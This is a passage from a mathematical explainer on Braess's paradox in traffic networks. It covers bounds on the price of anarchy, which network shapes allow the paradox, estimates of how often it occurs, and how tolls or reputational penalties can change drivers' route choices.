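The same proof works for other cost functions if we replace the quarter with the right fraction. Suppose a link had a second road beside it that always took as long as the link does at equilibrium. If all the link's drivers stayed on it, the two roads would take equal time, so this would be a user equilibrium. A controller could move some of those drivers to the second road, and the time saved would equal the overstatement in the proof. The worst price of anarchy on two parallel roads therefore limits the overstatement on every link, and so the loss in every network.

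Roughgarden concluded that two parallel roads are always enough to produce the worst total travel time compared with the system optimum, provided that one of them may have a constant travel time. The limit is therefore no lower for simple networks, or for networks with one origin and one destination. The harm from an added road, however, does depend on the shape of the network, because a road added beside two parallel roads never slows anyone.

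### How much closing roads can save

The Braess ratio is the equilibrium travel time with all roads open divided by the equilibrium time after the best choice of closures. It can be smaller than the price of anarchy because a planner who can only close roads has less power than a controller who assigns every driver a route. Pigou's two roads have a price of anarchy of 4/3 but a Braess ratio of 1, since the trip takes an hour with both roads open or with either one closed.

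With one origin and one destination, the Braess ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy. A controller could produce any traffic pattern that arises after closures while keeping every road open. The limits of 4/3 for straight-line cost functions and 2.15 for fourth powers therefore apply to the Braess ratio too. The table gives both measures for the running example with different numbers of drivers.

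| Drivers | Average minutes at the optimum | Braess ratio | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 56.25 | 1 | 1.07 |
| 4,000 | 64.69 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| 4,500 | 67.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 1 |

Steeper cost functions make the Braess ratio larger. If the two congestible links in Roughgarden's version take xᵈ hours instead of x, the trip still takes 2 hours with the shortcut, but 1 + (½)ᵈ hours without it. The ratio is 1.6 for d = 2 and 1.88 for d = 4, and it approaches 2 as d grows.

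Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues (2011), in *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing*, proved that closing c roads in a network with one origin and one destination divides the equilibrium travel time by at most c + 1, as Hisao Kameda had conjectured. One added road can therefore at most double the travel time in such a network, and it can already do so in Braess's network of four junctions.

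Closing several roads at once can cut travel time by a larger factor in larger networks. In *On the severity of Braess's paradox* (2006), Roughgarden constructed networks of n junctions in which closing roads divides the travel time by n/2. In the six-junction example, junctions A1 and A2 are near Start, and B1 and B2 are near End.

- Start–B2, A2–B1 and A1–End always take 1 hour.
- Start–A1, Start–A2, B1–End and B2–End take no time with up to 2,000 drivers. With 3,000 drivers, Start–A1 and B2–End take 2 hours, and Start–A2 and B1–End take 1 hour.
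- A1–B1 and A2–B2 always take no time.

Suppose 6,000 drivers make the trip. With A1–B1 and A2–B2 closed, 2,000 drivers take each of the three remaining routes. Each route has a single 1-hour link and no congestion, so the trip takes 1 hour. When the two free links open, 3,000 drivers go through A1 and B1, and the other 3,000 through A2 and B2. Both routes now take 3 hours. All three old routes also take 3 hours, so nobody gains by going back.

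Each additional pair of junctions adds another free link and another hour. Roughgarden also proved that the highest possible ratio for n junctions is n/2, rounded down if n is odd. Only closures that share no junctions with each other and don't touch the start or the end count towards the limit, so at most n/2 − 1 can count.

The construction depends on links that go from free-flowing to hours of delay when traffic rises by half. With fourth-power cost functions, the ratio cannot exceed 2.15, however large the network is. For a city with 10,000 junctions, the general limit would be 5,000, which is too high to be useful to a planner.

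### Finding the right roads to close

A planner can quickly calculate the equilibrium for any set of open roads, because the equilibrium is the spread of traffic that minimises the potential. The difficulty is the number of sets, since thirty roads that could each be open or closed give more than a billion.

When cost functions are straight lines, leaving every road open gives a travel time at most 4/3 of the best possible. Roughgarden proved that no efficient algorithm for choosing which roads to close can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. That would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt. For arbitrary cost functions, both results hold with a factor of n/2.

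The proof for straight-line travel times turns a known hard problem into a question about closures. The problem is to decide whether a network of one-way streets has a route from P to Q and a route from R to S that share no junction. The proof sets the travel time on every street to zero, then adds a start, an end and four new roads. Start–P and S–End take 1 hour, and Start–R and Q–End take x hours when a share x of the drivers uses them.

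If the two separate routes exist, the planner can close every other street. Half the drivers then travel through P and Q and half through R and S, and each needs 1½ hours. If no such routes exist, any open streets that connect P to Q and R to S also contain a shortcut from R to Q, because the two routes meet somewhere. All drivers take it, and the trip takes 2 hours. If the planner keeps only one of the two connections, the trip also takes at least 2 hours. An algorithm that always found closures with a travel time less than 4/3 of the best possible could therefore distinguish the two cases, and so would solve the hard problem of deciding whether the separate routes exist.

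The result rules out a guarantee for all networks, but a particular city's network may not be hard, and a method without a guarantee may still find good closures there. Tolls avoid the problem in theory. With convex cost functions, a planner can calculate the system optimum efficiently and charge each driver a toll equal to the delay they impose on others at that optimum.

### Several origins and destinations

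Most limits on the harm from an added road no longer hold when drivers have different destinations. Lin and colleagues found networks with only two pairs of origins and destinations in which adding one road multiplies travel times by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

Before the new road opens, two groups of drivers in these networks use separate routes. The first group's trip takes 1 unit of time and the second group's takes none. Certain links on both routes take no time at their normal load but a long time just above it. The new road lets some of the first group onto a link that the second group already fills. That link clogs, so some of the second group detour over a link that the first group fills, which then clogs as well. The congestion passes back and forth between the routes in this way, and the delays on successive links follow the Fibonacci numbers,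 in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

With 20 junctions, the first group's time rises from 1 to 9 and the second group's from 0 to 13. With 48 junctions, the times reach 6,766 and 10,946. Unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm for choosing which roads to close can miss the best result by an exponential factor.

These examples need even steeper links than the six-junction network. With 20 junctions, a link must go from free-flowing to fully clogged when its traffic rises by about a thousandth. Losses this large can't occur with straight-line cost functions, where closing roads can't divide every group's travel time by more than 4/3. If it did, total travel time would also be divided by more than 4/3, violating the bound.

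One group can still fare much worse than the total travel time suggests. Lin and colleagues cite a result by Dror Weitz on the longest trip any driver makes, which is how Braess judged traffic. When each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic and there are many origins and destinations, the longest trip at equilibrium can take about n/2 times as long as it would under the routing that minimizes the longest trip.

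### Drivers who accept slightly slower routes

The theorems so far assume that every driver takes the quickest route. Real drivers may misjudge travel times, prefer a familiar road or follow a navigation app onto a route that is a minute slower. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, studied traffic in which every driver's route takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the quickest one. With ε = 0.05, a driver's route can take up to 5% longer than the quickest.

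If drivers tolerate a route slightly slower than the quickest, everyone can save much more time than they give up. Suppose ten copies of Pigou's two roads are joined in a row, so that drivers choose ten times between a road that takes 1 hour and a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. At equilibrium, everyone takes the x road every time, and the trip takes 10 hours. If the drivers instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the 1-hour road at a different stage, each x road carries nine tenths of the drivers and takes 0.9 hours. Every trip then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who took the x road throughout would need 9 hours, so everyone is within about 1% of the quickest route, and everyone saves 9% compared with the equilibrium.

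Tolerance can also do harm, because drivers may settle on routes that are slightly slower for themselves but much worse for others. For polynomial cost functions of degree d, Cheng and Jiang proved that total travel time can fall or rise by a fraction of at most about √(dε) when ε is small. This limit holds for any number of links, origins and destinations, and some networks reach it. Their exact formulas for straight-line cost functions give the following limits.

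| Drivers accept routes up to | Largest possible fall in total time | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1% slower | 8.6% | 11% |
| 5% slower | 16% | 28% |
| 10% slower | 20% | 43% |

The limits are tighter for networks with one origin and one destination that can be built by joining roads only end to end or side by side. In such a network, if no route has more than h links, total time can fall by a share of at most about hε and rise by a share of at most ε. Braess's network is not of this kind, because its shortcut connects the middles of two routes. Cheng and Jiang used larger versions of it to show that total time can change by a share on the scale of √ε even when no route has more than three links.

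The 4,000-driver example is much less sensitive. When everyone takes the shortcut, an old route takes 85 minutes instead of 80, which is 6.25% longer, so drivers who accept a 5% longer trip would all still take the shortcut. If they accept 10%, a navigation app could keep 250 drivers on each old route. Those drivers would take 82.5 minutes and the others 75, and the average would fall from 80 to about 76. To keep the even split from before the shortcut opened, drivers on the old routes would have to accept a 65-minute trip when the shortcut would take 40.

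### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

The price of anarchy in the running example reaches its maximum of 4/3 only at 4,500 drivers. It is 1 with up to 2,250 drivers and with 9,000 or more. Averaged evenly over traffic levels from 0 to 9,000 drivers, it is about 1.11, so selfish routing takes about 11% more travel time than the best possible routing on average, and 33% more at worst.

Roughgarden and Tardos report a similar result by E. J. Friedman for networks in general. Let Γ be the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the equilibrium total with half the traffic. The theorem about doubled traffic implies that the price of anarchy is at most Γ. Friedman proved that for most levels of traffic between half and the full amount, the price of anarchy is only on the order of log Γ. A network whose travel times rise steeply near capacity can therefore have a very large worst-case loss and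 still lose little for most of the day.

The worst cases also require the links to match in a particular way. In the running example, the congestible links must take exactly as long as the slow ones at equilibrium, and the optimum must put exactly half as many drivers on them as the equilibrium does. A theorist can choose cost functions and traffic to meet these conditions, but nothing makes a real road network meet them on every link at once. The bounds therefore give a maximum for the loss in a city, but estimating the actual loss requires data on its roads and traffic.

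## Which networks are prone to the paradox, and how often it occurs

The limits in the last section come from networks that theorists designed to be as bad as possible, and the paradox may not be possible at all in an ordinary network. When all drivers share one start and one destination, whether it can occur depends only on how the roads connect. How often it occurs also depends on travel times and traffic, and estimates range from less than 1% to near certainty because they treat different things as random.

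### Shapes that rule the paradox out

A network is series-parallel if it can be built from single roads by joining parts end to end or side by side. Pigou's two roads are series-parallel, and so are ten copies of them in a row. Every network that is not series-parallel has a road that two routes use in opposite directions. In the 4,000-driver example, that road is the tunnel between A and B, once cars can drive through it both ways.

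*Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) proves that the paradox can occur in a network with one start and one destination if and only if the network is not series-parallel. Every network that is not series-parallel contains Braess's network of four junctions and five links, perhaps with extra junctions along the links and other roads around them.

The proof that series-parallel networks avoid the paradox compares the traffic before and after a new road opens, with the same number of drivers. It finds a route on which every link had traffic before the opening, and at least as much as after it. The search for this route splits the network into parts. If two parts lie side by side, one of them must have carried at least as many drivers before as after, so the search continues there. If they lie end to end, every driver passes through both, so each part contains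 a suitable stretch and the two stretches join up.

Before the new road opened, drivers used every link of this route, and Milchtaich shows that it was therefore one of the quickest. No link on it has become busier, so it takes no longer than before. At equilibrium nobody takes longer than the quickest route, so no driver's trip is slower than it was.

The search fails in the 4,000-driver example because every route includes a link that became busier when the tunnel opened. Each old route has a congestible link whose traffic rose from 2,000 drivers to 4,000, and the third route uses the tunnel, which had carried no one.

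To prove the other half of the theorem, Milchtaich takes a network that contains the Braess shape, gives the links in that shape travel times that produce the paradox, and makes all other roads too slow to use. This proves that the paradox can occur in that network, but the network's actual travel times may not produce it. As the proof section showed, even Braess's own four-junction network avoids the paradox if both congestible links lead out of the start.

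Almost every street map contains the shape. Two city blocks side by side are enough, because drivers crossing from one corner to the diagonally opposite one can take the street between the blocks in either direction. The theorem therefore rules out the paradox in a corridor of parallel highways, but not in a city centre.

A series-parallel network can still waste time. In Milchtaich's example, visitors to a seaside town choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday. The cost of a day is 2x at the North Beach and 2 + x at the more distant South Beach, where x is the share of visitors at that beach. Everyone goes north on both days, at a total cost of 4 each. If half went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, the total would fall to 3½ each. Closing a beach for a day would not help, as the theorem implies, but a rule that nobody may go north twice would produce this split.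 The equivalent on a road network is a ban on a turn, which removes one route and leaves every road open.

The theorem also assumes that all drivers judge routes alike. Suppose the town charged half the visitors a large fee for the North Beach on Saturday and the other half the same fee on Sunday. Each group would go south on the day it faced the fee, so nobody would pay it, and the cost would again fall from 4 to 3½. Higher charges would thus have made everyone better off, even in a series-parallel network. Milchtaich proved that when drivers differ, the paradox is impossible only if every route has a link that no other route uses. He left open what happens with several starts and destinations.

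Opening a road can make the paradox possible and closing one can rule it out, but never the reverse. Fiorenza, Gorla and Salvo (2026), in *A Decremental Algorithm for Checking the Possibility of Braess Paradox in Dynamic Nets*, use this to recheck a network of one-way streets each time a road closes. One-way streets complicate the check because some cannot be taken without passing the same junction twice. These streets cannot contribute to the paradox, but finding all of them is hard in general.

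Their algorithm, from October 2026, avoids the full search. It picks a loop of one-way streets and either finds the Braess shape, which shows that the paradox is possible, or finds a useless street in the loop and discards it. Once no loops are left, a quick test shows whether the remaining network is series-parallel. A useless street stays useless when others close, so the algorithm can keep its list between closures. For 1,000 links, an update takes on the order of 1,000 steps when averaged over many closures, compared with a million for a fresh check. The check ignores travel times, so it will almost always find that the paradox is possible in a dense street grid. It is more informative for sparse networks such as gas pipelines.

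### Networks with random travel times

The best-known estimate of how common the paradox is comes from Steinberg and Zangwill's *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox* (1983). Under assumptions they considered reasonable, they derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a new route to lengthen trips in a general network. They deduced from these conditions, without counting actual roads, that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur".

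Any estimate of how often the paradox occurs depends on what varies and over what range. In the 4,000-driver example, the shortcut slows everyone when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers. If every number of drivers up to 12,000 is equally likely, the chance of harm is one half, but it falls to one fifth on the same roads if the range extends to 30,000.

For Braess's four-junction network, the estimates are much lower than one half. Moreira and Zverovich cite calculations that Zverovich published in 2021, in which the travel times on the five links vary at random. The probability of the paradox was 6% with one distribution and as high as 14% with others.

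Models that assign travel times at random may overstate the risk of the paradox, because road classes tie a road's speed to its capacity. The paradox can occur only if some links are quicker than others when empty but clog more easily, but a motorway is both quicker than a back road and harder to clog. Moreira and Zverovich built this into a model in November 2026. They gave every link a class, starting with 1 for motorways, and each step down from there multiplies the fixed travel time by a factor k and the extra time per driver by a factor l.

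If k and l are equal and greater than 1, the paradox cannot occur, because links that clog more easily are also proportionally slower when empty. It also cannot occur if the slowest class of link takes at most twice as long as the fastest on empty roads, because a driver who takes the new road replaces one link with two, and under this condition two links never take less time than one.

For other cases, Moreira and Zverovich drew classes and factors at random, ten million times for each choice of distributions, and counted the networks in which the paradox occurs at some level of traffic. The share was below 3% in every case and mostly below 1.6%. With the type of distribution that had given 6% in the older calculation, the share was between 0.16% and 0.50%. The highest share, 2.9%, came from a k averaging 9.5 and an l averaging 1.5, which made back roads far slower than motorways but only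 a little easier to clog.

The model gives all roads of a class the same travel time, as if they were equally long. It can therefore hardly represent a link like the tunnel, which attracts drivers because it is so short. Moreira and Zverovich warn against reading their percentages as the frequency of the paradox on real roads.

In 2006, Valiant and Roughgarden proved that the paradox is almost certain in a large random network. In their model, every pair of junctions is equally likely to be joined by a road, and each road's travel time is a straight-line function of its traffic, with random coefficients. As the number of junctions grows, the probability approaches 1 that at some level of traffic, closing some set of roads shortens the trip by a constant factor.

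Such a network works like a huge version of Braess's. The middle has so many roads that drivers can cross it in almost no time, and nearly all the delay arises on the roads out of the start and into the destination. The middle acts as the shortcut, because it lets drivers take fast but easily clogged roads at both ends. The proof closes roads in the middle so that many drivers who leave on an easily clogged road must arrive on a slow one, or the other way round.

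The result applies only to networks with far more roads per junction than any city has. Each junction must connect to more than √n others, where n is the number of junctions, so a network of 10,000 junctions needs over 100 roads at each. Later work lowered this requirement. In *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, Chung, Young and Zhao proved a similar theorem for networks without bottlenecks, in which every small group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group. They allow curved cost functions, but the start and the destination must have nearly the same number of roads. They count the internet and the power grid among these networks, and conclude that the paradox is far from rare.

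Street networks don't meet the theorem's condition that every small group of junctions has more than four times as many neighbours as members. In a street grid, a 10 by 10 square of junctions has 100 members and only 40 neighbours, and the ratio of neighbours to members falls as the square grows. We therefore can't infer much about roads from the near certainty in these theorems. The theorems also show only that the paradox is nearly certain at some level of traffic, which the network may never carry.

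### Light and heavy traffic

In many networks, the loss from selfish routing is large only at intermediate levels of traffic. In networks with one start and one destination, a new road does almost no harm when this loss is close to zero, because the Braess ratio cannot exceed the price of anarchy.

For straight-line cost functions, Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, trace this to the potential that selfish drivers minimise, which includes only half of the time due to congestion. In light traffic there is hardly any congestion, so the potential nearly equals the total travel time, and the same spread of traffic minimises both. In heavy traffic nearly all of the travel time is due to congestion, so the potential is close to half the total, and again the same spread minimises both. The spreads that minimise the potential and the total differ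 most when fixed time and congestion time are similar.

In Pigou's two-road example, the relative loss shrinks when traffic is heavy. Suppose the second road takes an hour with 4,000 drivers on it. With up to 2,000 drivers in total, everyone should take the second road and does, so the price of anarchy is 1. It peaks at 4,000 drivers, then falls to 1.14 at 8,000 and 1.03 at 40,000. From 4,000 drivers up, the optimum always saves 1,000 hours, which is a shrinking share of the total as traffic grows.

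Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When is selfish routing bad?*, proved that in any network whose cost functions are polynomials, the price of anarchy approaches 1 as traffic shrinks towards zero and as it grows without limit. The result holds for any number of start-destination pairs, provided that each pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. If every pair also has a single quickest route on empty roads, the price of anarchy is exactly 1 in light enough traffic, because everyone takes that route in both the equilibrium and the optimum.

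They also constructed an exception from three roads side by side. For some whole number d of at least 2, the roads take the following times when x units of traffic use them:

- first road: xᵈ · (1 + ½ sin(log x))
- second road: xᵈ
- third road: xᵈ · (1 + ½ cos(log x))

All three times rise smoothly and ever more steeply, but the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic. It rises and falls in a cycle that repeats each time traffic grows about 535-fold.

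The external delay explains the difference. If every road's travel time were a multiple of xᵈ, the external delay a driver causes others would always be d times his own travel time. Drivers who equalise their travel times would then also equalise the sum of travel time and external delay, which is the condition for the optimum. On the first and third roads, the sine and cosine keep changing this ratio, however much traffic there is. The standard travel-time functions for roads do not behave this way, so the exception matters mainly because it limits what can be proved.

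Under polynomial cost functions, a road can carry any amount of traffic, though more slowly as traffic grows. A link that behaves like a queue has a maximum capacity, so the theorem on heavy traffic does not apply to it.

### Calculations on city maps

Youn and colleagues calculated the loss for real street maps. Their Boston network has 88 junctions and 246 one-way links, all on principal roads. They measured distances and counted lanes on Google Maps, assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere and a capacity of about 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane, and used a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

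travel time = time on the empty road × (1 + 0.2 · (traffic / capacity)¹⁰).

In the model, a road filled to capacity takes 1.2 times as long to drive as an empty one, and a road 20% over capacity takes 2.2 times as long. The user equilibrium and the system optimum were computed for different amounts of traffic, all going from a single start to a single destination.

They also closed one link at a time and recomputed the equilibrium. Most closures lengthened the trip, but a few shortened it.

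| | Boston | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Harvard Square to Boston Common | Borough to Farringdon | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel |
| Links in the network | 246 | 217 | 319 |
| Highest price of anarchy | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Vehicles per hour in the closure test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Links whose closure shortens the trip | 6 | 7 | 12 |

Between 2% and 4% of the links in each city therefore slow the trip in question. The maps mark these links with dotted lines but give no street names. Youn and colleagues note that the number and location of these links could change with a different start and destination. The calculation also leaves out all other traffic, and a street that slows drivers bound for Boston Common may help thousands going elsewhere. Youn and colleagues tested the Boston closures at 10,000 vehicles per hour because the price of anarchy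 is highest at that volume.

These figures describe computed equilibria. Nobody observed drivers in Boston spreading themselves as the model predicts, or closed the six links to test the prediction. The result depends on the formula, which uses a tenth power, much steeper than the usual fourth power.

A calculation with more realistic demand gave a much smaller loss. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues used a standard model of the main roads of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 528 pairs of starts and destinations and mostly fourth-power cost functions. They let each pair use only its five shortest routes. The price of anarchy was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rose and fell back towards 1. At typical traffic of about 360,000 trips per hour, it was 1.005.

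Closing roads cannot reduce total travel time below the system optimum, so in the Sioux Falls model it could save at most 0.5% of that time at that level of traffic, though some drivers might save more while others lose time. In the Boston model, the limit is about 23%. The two calculations use different demand, cost functions and permitted routes, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to the cities.

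Later researchers replaced some of these assumptions with data. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic records from Eastern Massachusetts to infer how many drivers travel between each pair of places and what they prefer, then estimated the price of anarchy from the resulting model. Monnot and others, in a study described by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, used the commutes of thousands of students in Singapore to estimate an upper limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 on the price of anarchy. Even if the true value were 1.22, closing roads could save at most 18% of total travel time.

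## Theory: adding a reputational penalty to the cost of a route

The calculations for Boston and Sioux Falls assume that drivers compare routes by travel time alone. In a town small enough for people to recognise each other's cars, a driver might also worry that neighbours will think badly of him for taking a shortcut that slows everyone else. If enough drivers avoided the shortcut for that reason, trips could get quicker without anyone closing a road.

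Beckmann and McGuire's method of adding up all the inconveniences of a trip in one unit can include the loss of reputation. The reputational penalty, p, is the number of extra minutes a driver would drive to avoid the loss of others' esteem from taking the shortcut. His perceived cost is his travel time, plus p if he takes the shortcut. Traffic still settles at a user equilibrium, now defined by perceived cost instead of travel time.

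No published model appears to add drivers' reputation to Braess's network, so the figures for the 4,000 drivers come from arithmetic on the standard model. They show the effect of a penalty of a given size, but not how large a penalty real drivers feel.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose S of the 4,000 drivers take the shortcut and the others split evenly between the old routes. Each congestible link then carries 2,000 + S/2 drivers, and the trip takes

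40 + S/100 minutes via the shortcut, and

65 + S/200 minutes on an old route.

The shortcut therefore saves 25 − S/200 minutes when S drivers take it, which is 25 minutes for the first driver and 5 minutes once everybody takes it. A penalty below 5 minutes deters nobody. If the penalty p is between 5 and 25 minutes, drivers leave the shortcut until the time it saves equals p, so 5,000 − 200p drivers remain on it. At 25 minutes or more, nobody takes the shortcut, and every trip takes 65 minutes, as it did before the shortcut opened.

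| Penalty p | Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes via the shortcut | Minutes on an old route | Average minutes | Perceived cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 | 80 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| 22.5 | 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 | 67.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 40 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

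Average travel time is lowest at p = 22.5, where traffic matches the system optimum. A driver who takes the shortcut uses one more congestible link than a driver on an old route. At the optimum, that link carries 2,250 drivers, and he delays them by a combined 22.5 minutes. A penalty of 22.5 minutes therefore makes him take into account the full delay he causes the others, as a toll on Pigou's second road would.

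### Why a mild penalty is worse than none

Total travel time never rises as the penalty p grows from 0 to 22.5 minutes, but drivers also bear the penalty itself. Up to p = 5, everyone still takes the shortcut, so each driver bears 80 + p minutes. Above that, each bears 90 − p, so a penalty between 0 and 10 minutes leaves every driver worse off than no penalty. At exactly 10 minutes the two effects cancel, because the drivers together save 30,000 minutes of travel time and the 3,000 who still take the shortcut lose 30,000 minutes' worth of esteem.

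The cost falls after p = 5 because drivers start to leave the shortcut. Each further minute of penalty takes 200 drivers off the shortcut and 100 off each congestible link, which makes each link a minute quicker. Drivers on an old route use one of these links, so their cost falls by a minute. Drivers on the shortcut use both and save two minutes of travel, but their penalty rises by a minute, so their cost also falls by one.

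The size of this trap depends on traffic. With 6,000 drivers and no penalty, all three routes take 90 minutes and half the drivers already use the old routes. Even a small penalty then moves some drivers off the shortcut, and the perceived cost falls as 90 − p, reaching 75 minutes at p = 15. With 3,000 drivers, a trip takes 60 minutes with or without the shortcut, and any penalty below 30 minutes makes them worse off. With 2,000, the shortcut saves time, and a stigma strong enough to keep everyone off it would add 15 minutes to the trip. The same disapproval that shortens trips at rush hour could therefore lengthen them in the middle of the day, when traffic is lighter.

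A toll has two advantages over a reputational penalty. It can change with the hour, and it raises revenue, which lost esteem does not. If drivers pay a toll worth 10 minutes to use the shortcut, the traffic is the same as with a 10-minute penalty, and each driver bears the same 80 minutes before any refund. But the town collects the equivalent of 30,000 minutes. If it refunds this in equal shares, each driver receives 7.5 minutes' worth and bears 72.5, the average travel time. With full refunds, the toll can't leave drivers worse off than no toll, whatever its size.

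### Tolls that nobody gets back

A toll without refunds works like a reputational penalty that is the same for every driver. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) studies such tolls and counts them as a burden on top of travel time. The analysis is meant for cases where returning the money is impractical, or where the "tax" is not money, such as a deliberate delay.

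In Roughgarden's version of Braess's network, the shortcut raises the trip from 1½ hours to 2. A tax equivalent to half an hour on the shortcut brings the trip back to 1½ hours, and nobody pays it because nobody takes the shortcut any more. Tolls equal to the delay each driver causes others do much worse here. They add the equivalent of half an hour to each of the two congestible links, and every route uses at least one of these. Traffic is the same as with the tax on the shortcut, but every driver pays a toll, which brings each driver's total cost to 2 hours, the same as with no toll.

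In the 4,000-driver example, the corresponding toll is 22.5 minutes on each congestible link, which produces the system optimum. Drivers on the old routes then face 67.5 minutes of travel and 22.5 of toll, and those on the shortcut face 45 of each, so every driver's total is 90 minutes. Without refunds, the tolls leave each driver 10 minutes worse off than no tolls would.

Cole and colleagues proved that tolls equal to the external delay never help drivers in any network with straight-line cost functions if nobody returns the money. On a link that takes ax + b minutes, such a toll adds ax, so each driver bears 2ax + b. Drivers who pay the toll therefore each bear as much as they would if there were twice as many of them and no toll. In the example, 2,000 drivers paying the toll would each bear 80 minutes, the same as 4,000 drivers without it. Adding drivers never reduces what each one bears,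 so 4,000 drivers paying the toll must each bear at least 80 minutes.

They also proved that no set of tolls in such a network does better for drivers than the best choice of road closures. As long as the same routes stay in use, drivers' cost changes linearly with a toll, so if raising the toll a little helps, raising it further helps at the same rate until nobody uses the road. The table for the 4,000 drivers follows this pattern, as perceived cost falls by a minute for every minute of penalty until the shortcut is empty. If drivers feel the whole loss, the best stigma in this example is one strong enough to keep everyone off the shortcut.

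Closing roads is not always the best that a burden can achieve when travel times rise more abruptly. A four-junction example from the same paper can be scaled to 4,000 drivers:

- Start–A and B–End take no time with up to 3,000 drivers, and 1 hour with 4,000.
- Start–B and A–End take 1 hour with up to 1,000 drivers, and 2 hours with slightly more.
- The shortcut takes no time.

If the shortcut is free, all 4,000 drivers take it and need 2 hours. If the town closes it, 2,000 drivers take each old route, overload the slow links and also need 2 hours. No other closures do better. But if taking the shortcut carries a penalty worth an hour, in money or esteem, 2,000 drivers take it and 1,000 use each old route. No link is overloaded, and each driver's travel time and penalty add up to 1 hour. For the shortcut drivers, that hour is all penalty, because they spend no time on the road. In this network,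 the penalty halves every driver's total burden even if nobody gains from it. In larger networks of n junctions, tolls can beat the best closures by a factor of n/2, which is also the most that tolls can improve on a network without them.

### When only some drivers care

People differ in how much they mind disapproval. Suppose that half of the 4,000 drivers would never take the shortcut and the other half don't care what anyone thinks. The 2,000 who refuse need 75 minutes and the others need 60, whereas everyone would need 80 if nobody refused. Nobody bears the penalty, because the drivers who would mind it stay off the shortcut.

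Traffic is the same if all 4,000 drivers feel a penalty of 15 minutes for taking the shortcut. The 2,000 who take it also lose 15 minutes' worth of esteem each, so every driver loses 75 minutes in travel time and esteem combined. The total loss is therefore smaller when half the drivers have strong scruples than when all of them have moderate ones.

Drivers who refuse the shortcut take less than 80 minutes when more than a quarter of all drivers refuse. If only 400 do, they need 83 minutes while the others need 76. The average falls to 76.7 minutes, but the refusers' trips take 3 minutes longer than before. When a share f of the drivers refuses, the shortcut is quicker than an old route by 5 + 20f minutes, so refusers could save more time by switching to it as their number rises. A penalty equivalent to 10 minutes keeps a quarter of the drivers off the shortcut, but keeping half off takes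 15 minutes, and keeping everyone off takes 25.

Scruples can also do harm if they are about the wrong road. Suppose 9,000 drivers each need 90 minutes whether or not the shortcut is open, and nobody uses a new bypass because it always takes 135 minutes. Now suppose half of the drivers feel a penalty of 50 minutes for each city they drive through, whichever route they take. With the penalty, an old route counts as 140 minutes for them and the shortcut as 190, so they take the bypass. The other 4,500 drivers find the city streets quieter and move onto the shortcut, which runs through both cities, until their trip again takes 90 minutes. The scrupulous drivers each lose 45 minutes, nobody gains any time, and average travel time rises by a quarter.

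*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) gives this example using tolls that only some drivers respond to. The tolls equal the external delay, but the paper also proves that any method of setting each link's toll without considering the rest of the network can increase total travel time on some networks. Disapproval of a particular kind of driving takes no more account of the network, since neighbours who frown on a car in the city centre are unlikely to have worked out where it would otherwise go.

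### When the stigma fades

Disapproval often weakens as a practice spreads, but a fixed penalty is the same whether everyone takes the shortcut or almost nobody does. Suppose instead that the penalty is p = 30(1 − s) minutes when a share s of the drivers takes the shortcut. The first driver to take it loses esteem worth 30 minutes, and the last loses none.

The shortcut also saves less time as more drivers take it. The saving, 25 − 20s minutes, falls from 25 to 5.

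| Share on the shortcut | Minutes saved | Penalty | Drivers then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 30 | stay off it |
| 25% | 20 | 22.5 | leave it |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | have no reason to move |
| 75% | 10 | 7.5 | join it |
| 100% | 5 | 0 | stay on it |

There are two stable outcomes. If nobody takes the shortcut, the trip takes 65 minutes, and a driver who took it would lose more in esteem than he saved in time. If everybody takes it, the trip takes 80 minutes, and nobody has a reason to stop using it. The tipping point is one half. With exactly 2,000 drivers on the shortcut, no driver has a reason to switch, but a few more would eventually lead everyone to take it, and a few fewer would lead everyone to abandon it.

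A temporary disturbance could therefore have a permanent effect. If roadworks on an old route pushed 2,500 drivers through the tunnel, and their neighbours got used to it, the other drivers would follow, and they would all keep using the tunnel after the roadworks ended. The town could reverse this by closing the tunnel until people again regarded using it as bad manners. When it reopened, no one would use it. This works only if disapproval recovers while the tunnel is shut, as the formula assumes.

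Drivers lose no esteem in either stable outcome, whereas they do under a mild fixed penalty. The penalty applies to nobody in the good outcome and has vanished in the bad one.

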